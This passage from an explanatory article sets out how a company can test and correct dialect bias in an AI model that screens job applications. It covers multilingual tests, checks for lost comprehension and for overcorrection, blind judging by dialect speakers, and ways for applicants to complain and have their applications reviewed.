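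If the product works in other languages, each needs its own test. Bui and colleagues found that in German, naming a dialect often triggers more bias than writing in it, so a fix based only on African American English texts could miss the bias triggered by the name.

The company must also check that the model still understands the dialect. A model trained to disregard grammar might also disregard the habitual "be", and so misread what some applicants wrote even while treating all applicants equally. The company can detect this by asking the model a few dozen questions about what AAE sentences mean, before and after the fix.

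The last check is for overcorrection, which may already have happened with names in hiring. Weak applications should still fail in both varieties, and no application should score higher because it is written in dialect.

### Who judges, and how people can complain

Speakers of the dialect should judge whether test texts sound natural and whether a rewrite keeps the meaning. People who know the job should judge which applicants can do it. Neither group should know which outputs came from the corrected model, and at least some of the judges should come from outside the team that built the fix. The native speakers in the steering study judged blind but were members of the research team. A language model can help sort large numbers of outputs, but it may have the same bias the company is trying to measure.

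Tests will miss some errors, so applicants need a way to report them. The company should tell applicants that a model scored their application, which answers it used and what it concluded. They should be able to complain in their own words, by phone or in writing. A person should review every complaint, because a model that sorts them could misread the same dialect again. Somebody who hasn't seen the original score should then make a new decision on the application. EU data-protection law already gives people the right to obtain human intervention in certain fully automated decisions and to contest them.

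Correcting one decision isn't enough if the same fault affected other applicants. The company should keep the original texts, the prompt and the model version for as long as applicants can complain. It can then rewrite the complainant's answer in the standard variety, run both versions through the screener, and look for the same error in other applications. If it finds other people who were wrongly rejected, it should contact them while there is still a job to offer them. It should also add both versions of the answer to the next paired test. A low number of complaints is poor evidence that the screener is fair, since few rejected applicants can tell that their dialect counted against them.
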